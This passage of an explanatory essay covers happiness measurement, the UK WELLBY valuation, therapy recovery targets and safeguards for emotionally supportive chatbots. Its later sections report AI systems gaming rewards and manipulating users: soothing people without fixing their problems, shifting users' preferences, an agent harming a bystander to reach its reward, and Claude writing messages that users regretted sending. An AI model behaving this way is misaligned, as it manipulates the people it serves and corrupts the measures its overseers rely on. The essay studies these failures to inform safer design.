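The recovery rate covers only people who attend at least two sessions, because the service needs two scores to compare. In 2022–23 the programme received 1.8 million referrals. About 1.2 million people started treatment, and 0.7 million had at least two sessions. Just under half of that last group recovered. Burke and colleagues calculate that the people who recovered were about 28% of everyone who started and 19% of everyone referred.

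These lower figures may not be fairer, because some people who leave after one session have got what they needed and others were never suitable for the service. But the 50% figure can stay the same while more people drop out early, and a service could even raise it by losing the patients least likely to recover.

Burke and colleagues also studied 121,534 referrals in Norfolk and Waveney, in the east of England. Among patients with a recorded result, 42.6% of those aged 16 or 17 recovered, compared with 70.7% of those over 70. People from deprived areas were less likely to recover and less likely to complete treatment. A service could raise its recovery rate by attracting older and richer patients, without improving its treatment.

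Recovery may not always last, either. Of 2,007 people who recovered in 2019–20, 39.4% were later referred to mental-health services again, compared with 53.1% of those who hadn't recovered. A new referral may mean a relapse, but it may also mean that someone found therapy useful and was willing to ask for it again.

There is less evidence that services have changed their behaviour to meet the target than that they have a reason to. Wheeler and colleagues' records end in 2012, before the NHS began linking payments to patients' results in April 2018. Those payments required reliable improvement and were made in full only if the patient also fell below the cut-offs. By Wheeler and colleagues' analysis, these terms should favour more severe cases. Their examples of actual gaming are anecdotes from hospitals, such as staff taking the wheels off trolleys so that the trolleys would count as beds.

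Services can also respond to a target as intended, by looking for better treatment. Thew and colleagues had ten therapists treat 43 patients with a flexible mixture of brief and intensive therapy, and chose reliable recovery as their main measure partly because recovery was the government's goal. The rate was 54.1%, against 44.7% for similar patients who had received the two kinds of therapy in sequence, and treatment took about four fewer sessions. However, the difference in recovery could be chance, and slightly more patients in the flexible group got reliably worse.

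### When the feeling is the illness

In treating depression, therapists and chatbots are still often right to target feelings, because the low mood, broken sleep and loss of interest are the illness. A woman with a secure job and a loving family can score 24 on the PHQ-9. She may have nothing in her circumstances to fix, and if her score falls to 12 and stays there, she has gained what she came for. A chatbot that helped her improve in this way would be changing her feelings without changing her circumstances, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that.

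Symptoms also affect circumstances. The man with the rent arrears will find it easier to fill in a benefit form once he can sleep and concentrate. The British government paid for the therapy programme partly because economists and clinical researchers had predicted that treatment would largely pay for itself, as people went back to work and needed fewer benefits.

Clark reports that employment status improved for 5% of the patients treated in the two pilot services, in Newham and Doncaster. The planners had assumed 4%. Some of these patients would probably have found work anyway, and without a control group the pilots could not show how many. Thew and colleagues cite later research in which the economic benefit was greatest among patients who reliably recovered, which gives some support to using the reliable recovery rule.

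In Wheeler and colleagues' records, 46.2% of patients with jobs met the recovery rule, compared with 28.9% of those on long-term sick leave. Depression can be both a cause and a result of losing a job, so a service that records employment as well as symptoms will understand its patients better than one that records only symptoms.

Few chatbot trials have measured outcomes beyond symptom scores. Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that they relied entirely on students' self-reports. The London trial of Wysa recorded whether patients had jobs, but with 46 people it had no realistic chance of detecting a change in employment.

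## Should measured happiness be a goal of public policy?

Richard Layard, an economist at the London School of Economics, helped persuade the British government to pay for its therapy programme. He also argues that governments should judge everything they do by how much it adds to people's happiness. A government that did this would be trying to raise a score for the whole country's feelings. As with a chatbot, that score could rise without any improvement in people's lives.

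### What governments ask

The OECD divides subjective wellbeing into people's judgements of their lives, their feelings over a recent period, and their sense that what they do is worthwhile. By 2023, close to 90% of its member countries were asking about life satisfaction in national household surveys.

In its 2025 update, the OECD cut its core questions to three, which take about a minute to answer. They cover life satisfaction, how worthwhile people find what they do, and their average pain over the past seven days. The pain question is the only one about feelings. The OECD chose it partly because the evidence for its validity is strong, and interviewers don't separate physical from psychological pain. If a survey has room for only one question, the OECD recommends life satisfaction.

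Since 2011, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile the things they do are, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) gives officials a standard way to convert life satisfaction ratings into money, but not the other three ratings.

### Half a point for a thousand people

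The Treasury's unit is the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Officials value it at £13,000 in 2019 prices. If a programme raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by half a point for a year, its benefit is

0.5 × 1,000 × 1 = 500 WELLBYs

500 × £13,000 = £6.5 million

The Treasury also gives a low value of £10,000 and a high one of £16,000, so the benefit could be from £5 million to £8 million. A £6 million programme would be worth paying for at the central value but not at the low one.

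These are still the official figures. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's main manual for assessing spending, refers officials to the 2021 guidance for the latest value. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she would update that guidance. Her reply, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), announced no new edition. Officials do adjust the value for inflation and economic growth. The Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics puts it at £15,920 in 2024 prices, which would make the example worth about £8 million.

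The low value comes from health policy, where the government values a year of life in full health at £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8, and the Treasury assumes that a life no better than death would rate 1. A healthy year is therefore worth seven points, which makes each point worth about £10,000. The high value comes from research on how much life satisfaction rises with income, which implies that a person on average earnings would pay about £15,600 for one more point. The £13,000 figure is the midpoint of the two, rounded.

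The choice of 1 is partly guesswork. One small study estimated that people become indifferent between living and dying at about 2. Using 2 instead would raise the low value to about £11,700.

HM Treasury gives a point of life satisfaction the same value whether a rich or a poor person gains it, which is meant to be fair. The value is also the same however the person gains the point, which matters for affect engineering. A hypothetical council could spend £400 on an adviser who sorts out a tenant's rent arrears, raising the tenant's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for a year, or £10 on a soothing app that raises it by 0.02 points for a year. The adviser costs £2,000 per WELLBY and the app £500, so the app looks four times as cost-effective, even though its users are still in arrears.

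The Treasury's rules should prevent this mistake. Officials may rank options by cost per WELLBY only if wellbeing captures everything that the options change, and here it leaves out the debt. They also need strong evidence that a policy caused the improvement. If the standard deviation is 2 points, a trial would need about 160,000 people in each group to detect a gain of 0.02, according to the rule of thumb for trial sizes. A council that relied on a much smaller trial could easily fund a policy whose apparent benefit was due to chance.

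The same method can put a value on a home. In *Measuring the Wellbeing Impacts of Temporary Accommodation & Social Housing*, the consultancy SQW surveyed residents of both kinds of housing and used Treasury guidance to convert the effects on their wellbeing into a figure for assessing land values.

### Why maximise happiness?

In *Happiness* (2005), Layard revives the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham's view that the best society is the one with the most happiness. We can explain why we want health, money or freedom by pointing to how people feel when they have or lack them, but Layard thinks nothing more basic explains why it matters that people feel good.

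Layard also argues for happiness as a goal on practical grounds. A government choosing between a hip operation, a park and a debt adviser needs a common unit to compare them. Money is the usual one, but clean air and friendship have no market price, and £100 means far more to a poor person than to a rich one. He would also give extra weight to the least happy.

Happiness data capture things that income data miss. The Treasury cites research in which unemployed people rate their lives 0.46 points lower than people with jobs, even after accounting for lost wages. The Treasury's method values that loss at £5,980 a year per person. ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) reports that economic output per head had recovered to 0.7% above its pre-pandemic level by late 2025, while average life satisfaction was still below its earlier peak.

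This is a good case for collecting the data and taking them seriously. Layard's further claim, that governments should aim for the highest total of measured happiness, needs much more support. The total has to be meaningful, track how people are doing, and keep tracking it when governments try to raise the total.

### Can anyone average happiness?

For much of the twentieth century, economists doubted that anyone could compare one person's feelings with another's and "effectively gave up" trying, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*. Interest returned in the 1970s. Bond and Lang's *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019) revived the doubts in a sharper, mathematical form.

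Answers to happiness questions can be ranked, but the distances between them are unknown. Suppose everyone in one town rates their life 6, while in a second town half the people answer 4 and half answer 9. The second town has the higher average, 6.5. But if the drop from 6 to 4 is a bigger change in how people feel than the rise from 6 to 9, the first town is happier on average. We can't tell from the answers alone which town is happier.

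Economists often try to avoid this by assuming that true happiness follows a bell curve and estimating its average from the answers. Bond and Lang show that this works only if both groups have exactly the same spread. Suppose happiness has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first group, and an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the second. Someone else could measure the same feelings on a scale that stretches the top, replacing each value *H* with e^*H*. Everyone keeps their place in the order, but the averages become

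e^(1 + 1²/2) ≈ 4.5 and e^(0.8 + 1.5²/2) ≈ 6.9

and the second group is now ahead.

This affects policy questions. In the Moving to Opportunity experiment, the US government gave families in public housing vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. An earlier version of the paper by Bond and Lang found that whether the vouchers made people happier depends on which of these two scales one uses. A companion paper, also called *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, covers eight other well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability. None of them holds without assumptions about the scale.

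People may also use the numbers differently. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) treats happiness and the answer as separate scales linked by a "reporting function", the rule a person uses to turn a feeling into a number. Bond and Lang tested whether groups share one rule, and the data consistently suggested that they don't. A chatbot could also change the rule by teaching people to save low numbers for real disasters, which would raise their answers while their feelings stayed the same.

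One reply is to compare medians, because stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out that the old results from the bell-curve models still hold if researchers read them as results about medians. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) makes a similar case. In the example above, the first group's median is higher on both scales. Using medians saves many rankings, but not the WELLBY, which adds up points across people. A programme that helped only the unhappiest tenth of a town could leave the median unchanged.

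A different reply is to check the numbers against what people do. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) uses about 700,000 yearly observations from surveys that return to the same people in Britain, Germany and Australia, the longest covering 34 years. The paper compares people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health with whether, a year later, they had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single rating predicted these events better than a set of facts about income, education, family and work, though often only slightly. The chance of leaving also fell fairly steadily with each extra point of satisfaction.

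That steadiness shows that people aren't choosing numbers at random, and it is what we would expect if the steps on the scale were about equal. It doesn't prove that they are, because the relationship between feeling and leaving could be curved in a way that hides uneven steps. The ratings also covered parts of life, not life as a whole, and a man who hates his flat may stay because he can't afford a deposit on another.

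Liu and Netzer (2023) tested the usual assumptions using how long people take to answer. Someone who is firmly "very happy" should answer faster than someone who hesitates between two options, so response times can reveal differences in feeling among people who choose the same answer. The assumptions held for some common survey questions and failed for others.

The scales therefore seem good enough for large, repeated differences, such as the one between people with and without jobs. They are a weak basis for choosing between two programmes that differ by a few hundredths of a point, especially if one helps people at the bottom of the scale and the other helps people near the top.

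### People who expect little

Even a perfect scale would record only how people see their lives, and people who have always been deprived may not complain. The economist Amartya Sen raised this objection in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), which describes a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only about 2.5% of the widows, who were a badly deprived group. Sen (2002) also pointed out in the *British Medical Journal* that people in Kerala, the Indian state with the highest life expectancy, reported far more illness than people in Bihar, where life expectancy was much lower.

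The philosopher Martha Nussbaum calls such contentment an adaptive preference, meaning that people have adjusted their wants to what they can get. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes women in a dry district of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about their situation before a government programme encouraged them to discuss it, but afterwards they demanded better services. Judged by a happiness score, the programme might well have seemed a failure, at least until the women got clean water.

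Defenders of happiness data reply that people adapt less than this suggests. Sen's examples are about health, not life satisfaction, and HM Treasury reports that life satisfaction stays low for as long as unemployment lasts and that mental illness also has a lasting effect. But people notice losing a job, and most of their neighbours still have work. Adaptation is probably strongest where a hardship is lifelong and everyone nearby shares it.

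The maximiser would then help the wrong people first. Suppose two tenants live in equally damp flats. One moved in last month, rates his life 5 and would gain 1.5 points from a dry flat. The other has lived with damp for twenty years, rates his life 7 and would gain 0.3. The damp is equally bad for both men's lungs, but moving the first man would produce five times as many WELLBYs. A chatbot that helped the first man get used to the damp would also remove most of the measured benefit of moving him.

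### The experience machine

Even a person with no false beliefs about what they could get might object to a life that only felt good. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Once inside, they would think it was all real. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

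Life satisfaction has the same problem, although it is a judgement and not a feeling. The person in the tank believes they have written the novel, and could sincerely rate their life 10.

Later experiments make the refusal harder to interpret. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students to imagine that they were already in the machine. When they were told nothing about their real lives, 46% said they would stay. That rose to 87% if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and was 50% if they were really a rich artist in Monaco. If people cared above all about reality, nearly everyone should want to leave for Monaco. Many seem to prefer whatever life they think they already have, so some of those who turn down Nozick's machine may just dislike upheaval.

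In *Nozick's experience machine*, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that fewer than a third of the people they asked would enter the machine, but about half would take a less drastic option, a pill that gave them similar experiences. Nearly nine in ten would take a pill that improved their overall functioning.

So the thought experiment doesn't show that contact with reality outweighs everything else, and a prisoner may reasonably choose the tank. But about half of De Brigard's students would leave a pleasant illusion for a real life they knew nothing about, which would be strange if only feelings mattered to them. People seem to want both good feelings and a real life, and a government that maximised only one would neglect something they want. The dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky over machines that seek smiles was partly about whether a machine would learn that people want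 both.

### When the government marks its own work

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer have long studied happiness, but they think governments should not try to maximise it. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007), they argue that happiness surveys have worked partly because nothing depended on the results. Once an index becomes a policy goal, politicians have a reason to manipulate it and citizens to answer strategically.

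A government could raise measured happiness without forging any data. It could report whichever of several happiness questions was improving, or switch from home visits to telephone interviews, which produce happier answers. It could also benefit from gaps in who is surveyed. The ONS warns that some of its household surveys may not represent people who live outside private homes. If a man who is behind on his rent loses his flat and moves into a hostel, his low score may drop out of the survey, which would raise the average.

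Respondents can do as much damage by answering dishonestly. If a tenth of the people surveyed in a town answer 2 instead of 7 because they hope for more money, the average falls by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. That equals the whole effect of the programme in the WELLBY example and would make the town look £6.5 million worse off for every 1,000 residents.

Governments manipulate other statistics too. Argentina published false inflation figures for years after 2007, but other countries did not stop measuring inflation as a result. An independent statistics office can set the questions in advance, choose respondents at random and keep their answers anonymous. One person in a sample of many thousands also has little to gain from lying.

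These protections work best when the survey has no direct consequences for the people answering it or the people running it. They weaken as the stakes become more local, as with England's recovery target for therapy services, where each service gains from its own patients' scores. Happiness is also harder to check than inflation, because outsiders could compare Argentina's figures with prices in the shops, but nobody can verify a person's rating of their own happiness.

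Frey and Stutzer would rather give the findings to voters to debate. Researchers can report, for example, that unemployment hurts people more than the loss of wages alone would explain, and the public can decide what to do about it. This keeps the information available and removes much of the reason to falsify it, but a finance ministry still has to choose between funding the park and funding the debt adviser.

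### A dashboard of circumstances

The usual alternative is to publish several measures without combining them. Bond told Medical Xpress (2019) that a single summary score is "really seductive" but usually not the best policy. Lang would look beyond economic output to measures such as suicide rates, life expectancy and environmental damage.

Sen and Nussbaum would judge a society by people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, such as staying healthy, taking part in politics or living without fear of violence. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat more. A capability measure distinguishes them even if both say they are content.

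In February 2026 the ONS launched seven headline measures: life satisfaction, trust in other people, trust in government, health, output per head, greenhouse gas emissions, and young people not in work or education. A larger dashboard covers 59 measures. Most of these describe circumstances or relationships, though several depend on what people report. For example, the share of adults who say their health is good fell from 76.0% to 70.9% in five years, and the life-satisfaction figure alone would not show that health was part of the problem.

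A dashboard makes affect engineering much harder to hide. If tenants' mood rises while their arrears and evictions stay the same, officials can see both. To hide the mismatch, someone would have to falsify county court records as well as survey answers.

A drawback of a dashboard is that nobody knows how to combine its measures. If evictions fall and loneliness rises, it doesn't show whether things have got better overall. A dashboard also gives politicians more results to choose from. With 59 independent measures and the usual 5% significance threshold, about three would appear to change in a year when nothing really had, and a minister could announce whichever appeared to have improved. Layard's supporters can fairly reply that officials who refuse to state how much weight they give each measure are still weighting them.

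New Zealand combines the two approaches. According to Carnegie UK's *Wellbeing Cost Benefit Analysis* (2026), the New Zealand Treasury has used a standard tool since 2015 that puts money values on effects in 12 areas of wellbeing, with WELLBYs as one input among several. The UK Treasury tells officials not to choose projects by their ratio of benefits to costs alone. Using several kinds of evidence in this way seems about right. A WELLBY is useful for comparing two ways of helping people with loneliness, where the feeling is most of what matters, but for a housing programme the first thing to check is whether people have somewhere dry to live.

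### When is it right to change only the feeling?

None of this shows that governments, therapists or chatbots should not try to change how people feel. A therapist can ease a widow's grief or cure a phobia without changing the patient's circumstances. How does that differ from talking a tenant out of complaining?

A phobia is the simplest case. A woman in England who is terrified of house spiders fears something that can't hurt her, so calming her corrects a mistake. But a tenant whose landlord has left the heating broken since October has reason to be angry, and calming him may remove a correct judgement that the landlord has wronged him. This suggests a first criterion, whether the feeling fits the facts.

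Whether an emotion fits the facts can't be the only criterion for changing it. A widow's grief fits the facts, since she has lost what she thinks she has lost, but it would be cruel to refuse her help on that ground. The philosopher Dan Moller, in *Love and Death* (2007), worries about how quickly most people recover from a spouse's death, because the recovery may hide from them how much the person mattered. But that concern is for the widow to weigh, and she can want to sleep again without wanting to forget her husband. A second criterion is therefore whether the person asked for the change.

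The third criterion is whether the person would endorse the change on learning how it was done. Asking for the change isn't enough either, because people can ask for a result without knowing how they will get it. Suppose the widow asks a chatbot to make her feel better, and it does so by persuading her that her husband had never loved her much. She got what she asked for, but she would be horrified to find out how.

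| Case | Does the feeling fit the facts? | Did the person ask? | Would they endorse the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A therapist treats a fear of spiders by gradual exposure | No | Yes | Yes |
| A therapist treats depression | Partly | Usually | Usually |
| A counsellor helps a widow to live with grief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A landlord's chatbot soothes a tenant who wants repairs | Yes | No | No |

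Depression is a harder case than the table suggests. The man with rent arrears does owe two months' rent, but he is wrong to believe that nothing he does will ever help. A good therapist works only on the second belief. Whether his feelings fit the facts therefore has to be checked one belief at a time, and a chatbot's assurance that everything is fine fails that check even if it makes him feel better. Severe depression can also stop someone from asking for help, so doctors sometimes have to act first and hope that the patient will agree later.

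The second criterion also has friendlier exceptions. People often cheer each other up without being asked, and hardly anyone minds. This is harmless mostly because it meets the third criterion. You are touched to learn that your friend suggested a walk because you looked miserable. But the man has reason to feel used if he learns that an assistant told him a joke because the company was about to ask for his rating, even though the joke was just as funny.

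The third criterion seems to matter most, then, but Carroll and colleagues found a weakness in it when they studied AI systems that change people's preferences: the change itself may have produced the person's endorsement. A tenant whom a chatbot has taught not to care about damp may learn exactly how it was done and be grateful. Asking him beforehand helps, since he would probably have refused. It doesn't help with Nussbaum's women, who had adapted long before anyone asked them. For people like them, we have to rely on the first criterion, and someone else has to check their water supply.

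Governments have a further difficulty because they can't ask everyone. A ministry that secretly put a mild antidepressant in the water supply might raise average life satisfaction, but it would fail the second criterion for millions of people. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein borrow a test from the philosopher John Rawls, that a government should not adopt any policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. This test applies the third criterion to a whole population. Free therapy for people who ask for it would easily pass the test.

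Justified anger tests all three at once. Nussbaum, in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), thinks anger usually includes a wish for payback that does nobody any good, and she would welcome a calmer tenant who still wanted his heating fixed. Amia Srinivasan, in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), argues against a long tradition of advising people not to be angry. She thinks people can be right to be angry about an injustice even when the anger makes their own lives worse. They disagree about whether the tenant should stay angry, but neither gives a reason to stop him from complaining.

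If a tenant without heating asks an assistant at midnight to help him calm down and sleep, it should help, because he asked and would be happy to learn that it used a breathing exercise. It becomes a problem if the assistant does this every night and never mentions that the council can order a landlord to make repairs. If the same boiler serves ten flats, all ten tenants could ask to be soothed, approve of how it was done, and still spend the winter without heating because none of them rang the council.

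## Which design and testing safeguards work?

A developer may want an assistant that calms a distressed tenant and also tells him that the council can order repairs. Rewarding the assistant for improving his mood encourages only the calming, because the advice may not cheer him up. The developer can change the reward, or test whether the product soothes people without helping them with the underlying problem. There is little evidence for either approach. Researchers have tried two of the proposed rewards in simulations and another has not been tried, while the tests that AI companies publish mostly assess what the model writes rather than its effect on the reader.

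### Keep the score out of the reward

The simplest safeguard is to measure people's feelings but never use the measurements to train the model. If average mood drops after an update, staff look for the cause, but a rise doesn't count in the model's favor.

This works only if the score also has little influence on which version the company releases. Wahi limits how much optimisation can exploit a score's errors to M × √(d/2), where M is the range of the errors and d measures how strongly the company selects on the score. Suppose a company discards any version of its assistant whose mood score falls in the bottom 5%. Then d is about 0.05, and the selection can inflate the score by at most 0.16 of M. If the company instead releases the best-scoring of 20 versions, d is about 2.05 and the limit is larger than M, so it no longer constrains the inflation.

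For years, Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people which content they found most meaningful. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reconstructs how, from late 2017, the company used such answers to train a model that predicted "meaningful interactions", ranked posts by the predictions, and set its product teams the same goal. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that a related change to video had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, so the company gave up some engagement. But it published no evaluation of whether anyone felt better, and the survey answers could no longer serve as an independent check because the company had built them into the ranking.

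Developers may lose less than it seems by not using mood as a reward. Huang and colleagues' method, CARE, raised the simulated user's emotion more than Tencent's RLVER did, although only RLVER rewarded that emotion directly.

Most alarms go off when a score falls, so they miss soothing, which makes the score rise. To catch it, staff would also have to investigate unexplained gains, which few companies have much reason to do.

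Rare harms are also hard to detect accurately. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 135 of the 150 who are attached and about 1,000 who aren't, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. That is accurate enough for choosing which conversations to study, but not for deciding which users to treat as dependent.

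### Ask later, and ask about facts

A company could reward an assistant for outcomes in the person's life rather than for the person's emotional state. Examples include a benefit claim paid by the council, a repaired boiler or a call to a friend. Someone outside the conversation would check whether the outcome happened, at a time the assistant can't choose, so the assistant couldn't earn the reward by briefly lifting the person's mood.

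The evidence for this is indirect. In the booking experiments, adding a reward for completed tasks removed the harm done by rewarding sentiment alone. The Oxford trial of warm and cold chatbots found a difference in mood after each chat but none in emotional health after a month, so a reward based on the later scores would not have favoured warmth. When YouTube penalised clickbait, people watched less at first, but viewing recovered within months, according to a book by the investor John Doerr that Partnership on AI cites. A company that judged the change after a week might have reversed it.

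In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI similarly says it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave "having done what you came for", and that a shorter visit may be a sign of success. The post gives no method for checking whether people did what they came for. OpenAI also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness. On that measure, someone who returns every night for reassurance about his rent looks like a better result than someone who solved the problem in one visit.

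Facts about what happened to users are slow and expensive to collect, whereas a mood rating arrives within seconds. Suppose 30% of tenants who ask about a broken boiler get it repaired within two months, and a better assistant would raise that to 35%. To detect the difference, the company would need about 1,400 such tenants for each version, by the usual rule of thumb. It would also have to wait two months and get the tenants' permission to find out what their landlords did. Such facts are therefore more useful for choosing between two finished versions than for training individual replies, where models learn faster from quick feedback.

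An assistant can also game targets based on facts. If the company rewards claims filed, the assistant may file hopeless ones. If it rewards contact with friends, the assistant may write the messages itself, as Claude did for some people who later regretted sending them. Rewarding claims that the council pays is safer, but payment also depends on the council. Much real help, such as helping a widow sleep again, leaves no record.

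### A veto instead of an average

NeMo's averaging rule lets a gain in comfort make up for a loss in clear thinking. Under a veto it could not. The reward would be

r = mood gain, if no protected outcome falls by more than ε; otherwise 0

where ε is a small tolerance. The reply that talked the man out of opening his landlord's letters earned +0.3 under NeMo's rule, and here it would earn nothing.

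Companies need the tolerance because measurements are noisy. Suppose a company protects five outcomes and compares two equally good versions. With no tolerance, at least one outcome will appear to fall 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), so the company could release almost nothing. If it counts only falls so large that chance would produce them 5% of the time for each outcome, it still blocks 23% of harmless updates.

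Small losses can add up even when each is within the tolerance. If ten updates each made users 0.1 points worse off on some measure, every update would pass a limit of 0.15, but the total loss would be a full point. Comparing each version with a fixed early version, instead of the previous one, prevents this.

The company also has to choose which outcomes to protect. If the assistant must never lower someone's mood, even briefly, it can't tell anyone bad news. It makes more sense to protect outcomes that comfort tends to displace, such as people understanding their situation and doing something about it.

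OpenAI already uses something like a veto for some risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block the company's own staff from using the model. Its tests of mental health and emotional reliance seem to carry less force. One set uses simulated users who push the model towards bad replies over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, shows how the new default model for paying users compared with the previous one:

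| Unacceptable replies to adversarial simulated users | Previous model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Self-harm | 3.3% | 9.9% |

OpenAI called the self-harm result a statistically significant regression but released the model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The decision may have been right, since the simulated conversations are deliberately extreme. But if the company can overrule a test with a more favourable one, the test can't block a release on its own. In April 2025 OpenAI had also let favourable reactions from real users outweigh a warning from human testers.

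### Give no credit for changing the person

Another approach is to let the system affect people's minds but remove its incentive to do so. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start from "delicate" states, where it's hard to say what the state ought to be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. They suggest political beliefs as an example. The standard by which a person judges their own life would be another.

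The designer draws a diagram of every route by which an action can affect the reward, then removes the routes that pass through the delicate state. In practice, this means calculating the reward as if the person's mind had developed the way it would have after some default action:

ordinary reward = f(circumstances after the action, mind after the action)

path-specific reward = f(circumstances after the action, mind after the default)

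Suppose a man in arrears rates his life 3. He would rate it 6 if he cleared the arrears, or if an AI assistant persuaded him that having a home doesn't matter. An ordinary reward based on his rating would be 6 in both cases. A path-specific reward would be 6 for clearing the arrears and 3 for persuading him, because it applies the standard he would have had without the persuasion.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay put whatever it does, so it goes the long way.

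In a further test, the second agent acted at random a tenth of the time. When it accidentally pushed the person into the river, it then took the shorter route, which was now clear. The objective removes any incentive to push people into the river on purpose, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid doing so by accident.

The same gap appeared in a simulated recommender system, where users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Three versions of the method reduced the drift in users' tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But tastes still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were completely random. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only where unmotivated behaviour rarely does harm, a condition they call stability. Chat assistants may not meet this condition, because a model trained on human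 writing will comfort upset people whether or not it is rewarded for doing so.

The method also needs a prediction of what the user would have thought if the assistant had acted differently. Experiments can't measure this beyond a single step without further assumptions, so developers have to rely on a simulation. Beliefs are also hard to observe. Somebody must also decide which states count as delicate. Therapy apps are meant to change the patient's state of mind, so an objective that ignored it would not reward curing a fear of spiders.

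Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise a recommender's influence on users' tastes. They train a model on records of past users to predict how a new recommender would change people's tastes. They then score its choices by three standards: the tastes users have now, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which roughly approximates having no recommender.

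| Recommender trained for the long term | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system gave people what they had come to want, which had no value by their original preferences. The penalty largely fixed this. Engagement, the measure that companies earn money from, fell by 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

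These results come from simulated users, in a setting designed to reward manipulation. The method would be harder to evaluate on real people, because their true preferences can't be looked up. Using their learned model of users, the researchers estimated the unpenalised recommender's total score at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, so a developer could have picked the better one, but would have greatly underestimated how bad the worse one was.

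The penalty is one term in a weighted sum, so the system can still change what people want if the gain in engagement is large enough. The penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed.

### Penalise mirroring

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, target a narrower behaviour. They argue that the adults who rate replies for AI companies prefer comfort to challenge, and that teenagers trained on such comfort will get too little practice at handling their own feelings. They would subtract a penalty when the emotional tone of a reply is too close to the tone of the message it answers:

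R = R_helpful − λ × max(0, similarity − τ)

A sentiment model trained on tweets measures the similarity, which has a maximum of 1. The suggested settings are 0.1 for λ and 0.3 for τ. The proposal would also replace the human raters with a language model that follows principles from cognitive behavioural therapy, and switch the assistant to a cooler manner when a classifier detects strong emotion.

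The paper doesn't test its proposals. It argues for them and plans experiments that would begin with experts rating 500 pairs of replies and end with a supervised trial among adolescents. The indirect evidence is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be cold stayed about as accurate as the originals, so a cooler tone needn't make a model worse at answering questions. But adults in the Oxford trial who talked to a cold model for a month ended with no better emotional health than those who talked to a warm one.

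The suggested numbers may also make the penalty too weak. The largest possible penalty is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. If raters give a mirroring reply 0.80 and a more challenging one 0.70, the mirroring reply still scores higher after the full penalty, 0.73 to 0.70.

A stronger penalty would expose a different flaw, because similar tone is not the same as flattery. The penalty might apply to "That's awful, and he can't legally leave you without heating" because it matches the tenant's tone, but it wouldn't apply to "Don't worry, it'll all be lovely by spring!" A model trained hard against this penalty could learn to stay cheerful however distressed the user is.

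Jiao and colleagues also acknowledge that users may leave for a more flattering rival, and that a model trained to stay neutral may respond coldly to someone in real danger. They want strict overrides for emergencies. These would depend on a classifier recognising the emergency.

### What the laboratories test

OpenAI built its first test of emotional reliance from conversations that its existing models had handled badly. Another language model checks whether each reply breaks the company's policy, for example by encouraging an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 97.6% with the October version.

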